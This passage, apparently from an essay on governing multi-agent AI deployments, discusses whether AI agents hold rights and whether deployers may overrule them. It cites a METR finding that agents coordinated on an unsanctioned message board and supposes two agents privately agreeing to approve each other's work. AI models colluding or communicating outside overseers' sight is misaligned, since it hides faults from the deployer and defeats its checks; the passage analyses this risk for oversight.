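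Another difference is that AI agents have no established claim to liberal rights. List treats AI systems like companies in this respect. He thinks an entity must be conscious, or at least have the potential to be, to have rights for its own sake. He saw very good reasons to think that AI systems at the time did not meet this condition, but he did not rule out that later systems might. If he is right, the security agent's final word on safety serves only to get accurate answers, and the deployer wrongs nobody by taking it away. But an agent may act for a person who does have a claim. If a customer's own AI agent decides whether the company may keep the customer's records, the deployer can't overrule that agent as freely as it could overrule the security agent.

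Human members can also influence one another before they vote, but AI agents may do so much faster and through channels that the deployer didn't plan. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents had coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had sanctioned. The control theorem still holds when agents communicate, because it covers every profile, however the profile came about. But the deployer's reason for using two agents may no longer hold. If the security agent and the specification agent agreed privately to approve each other's items, the deployer would see two approvals and no objections, as it would if the code had no faults.
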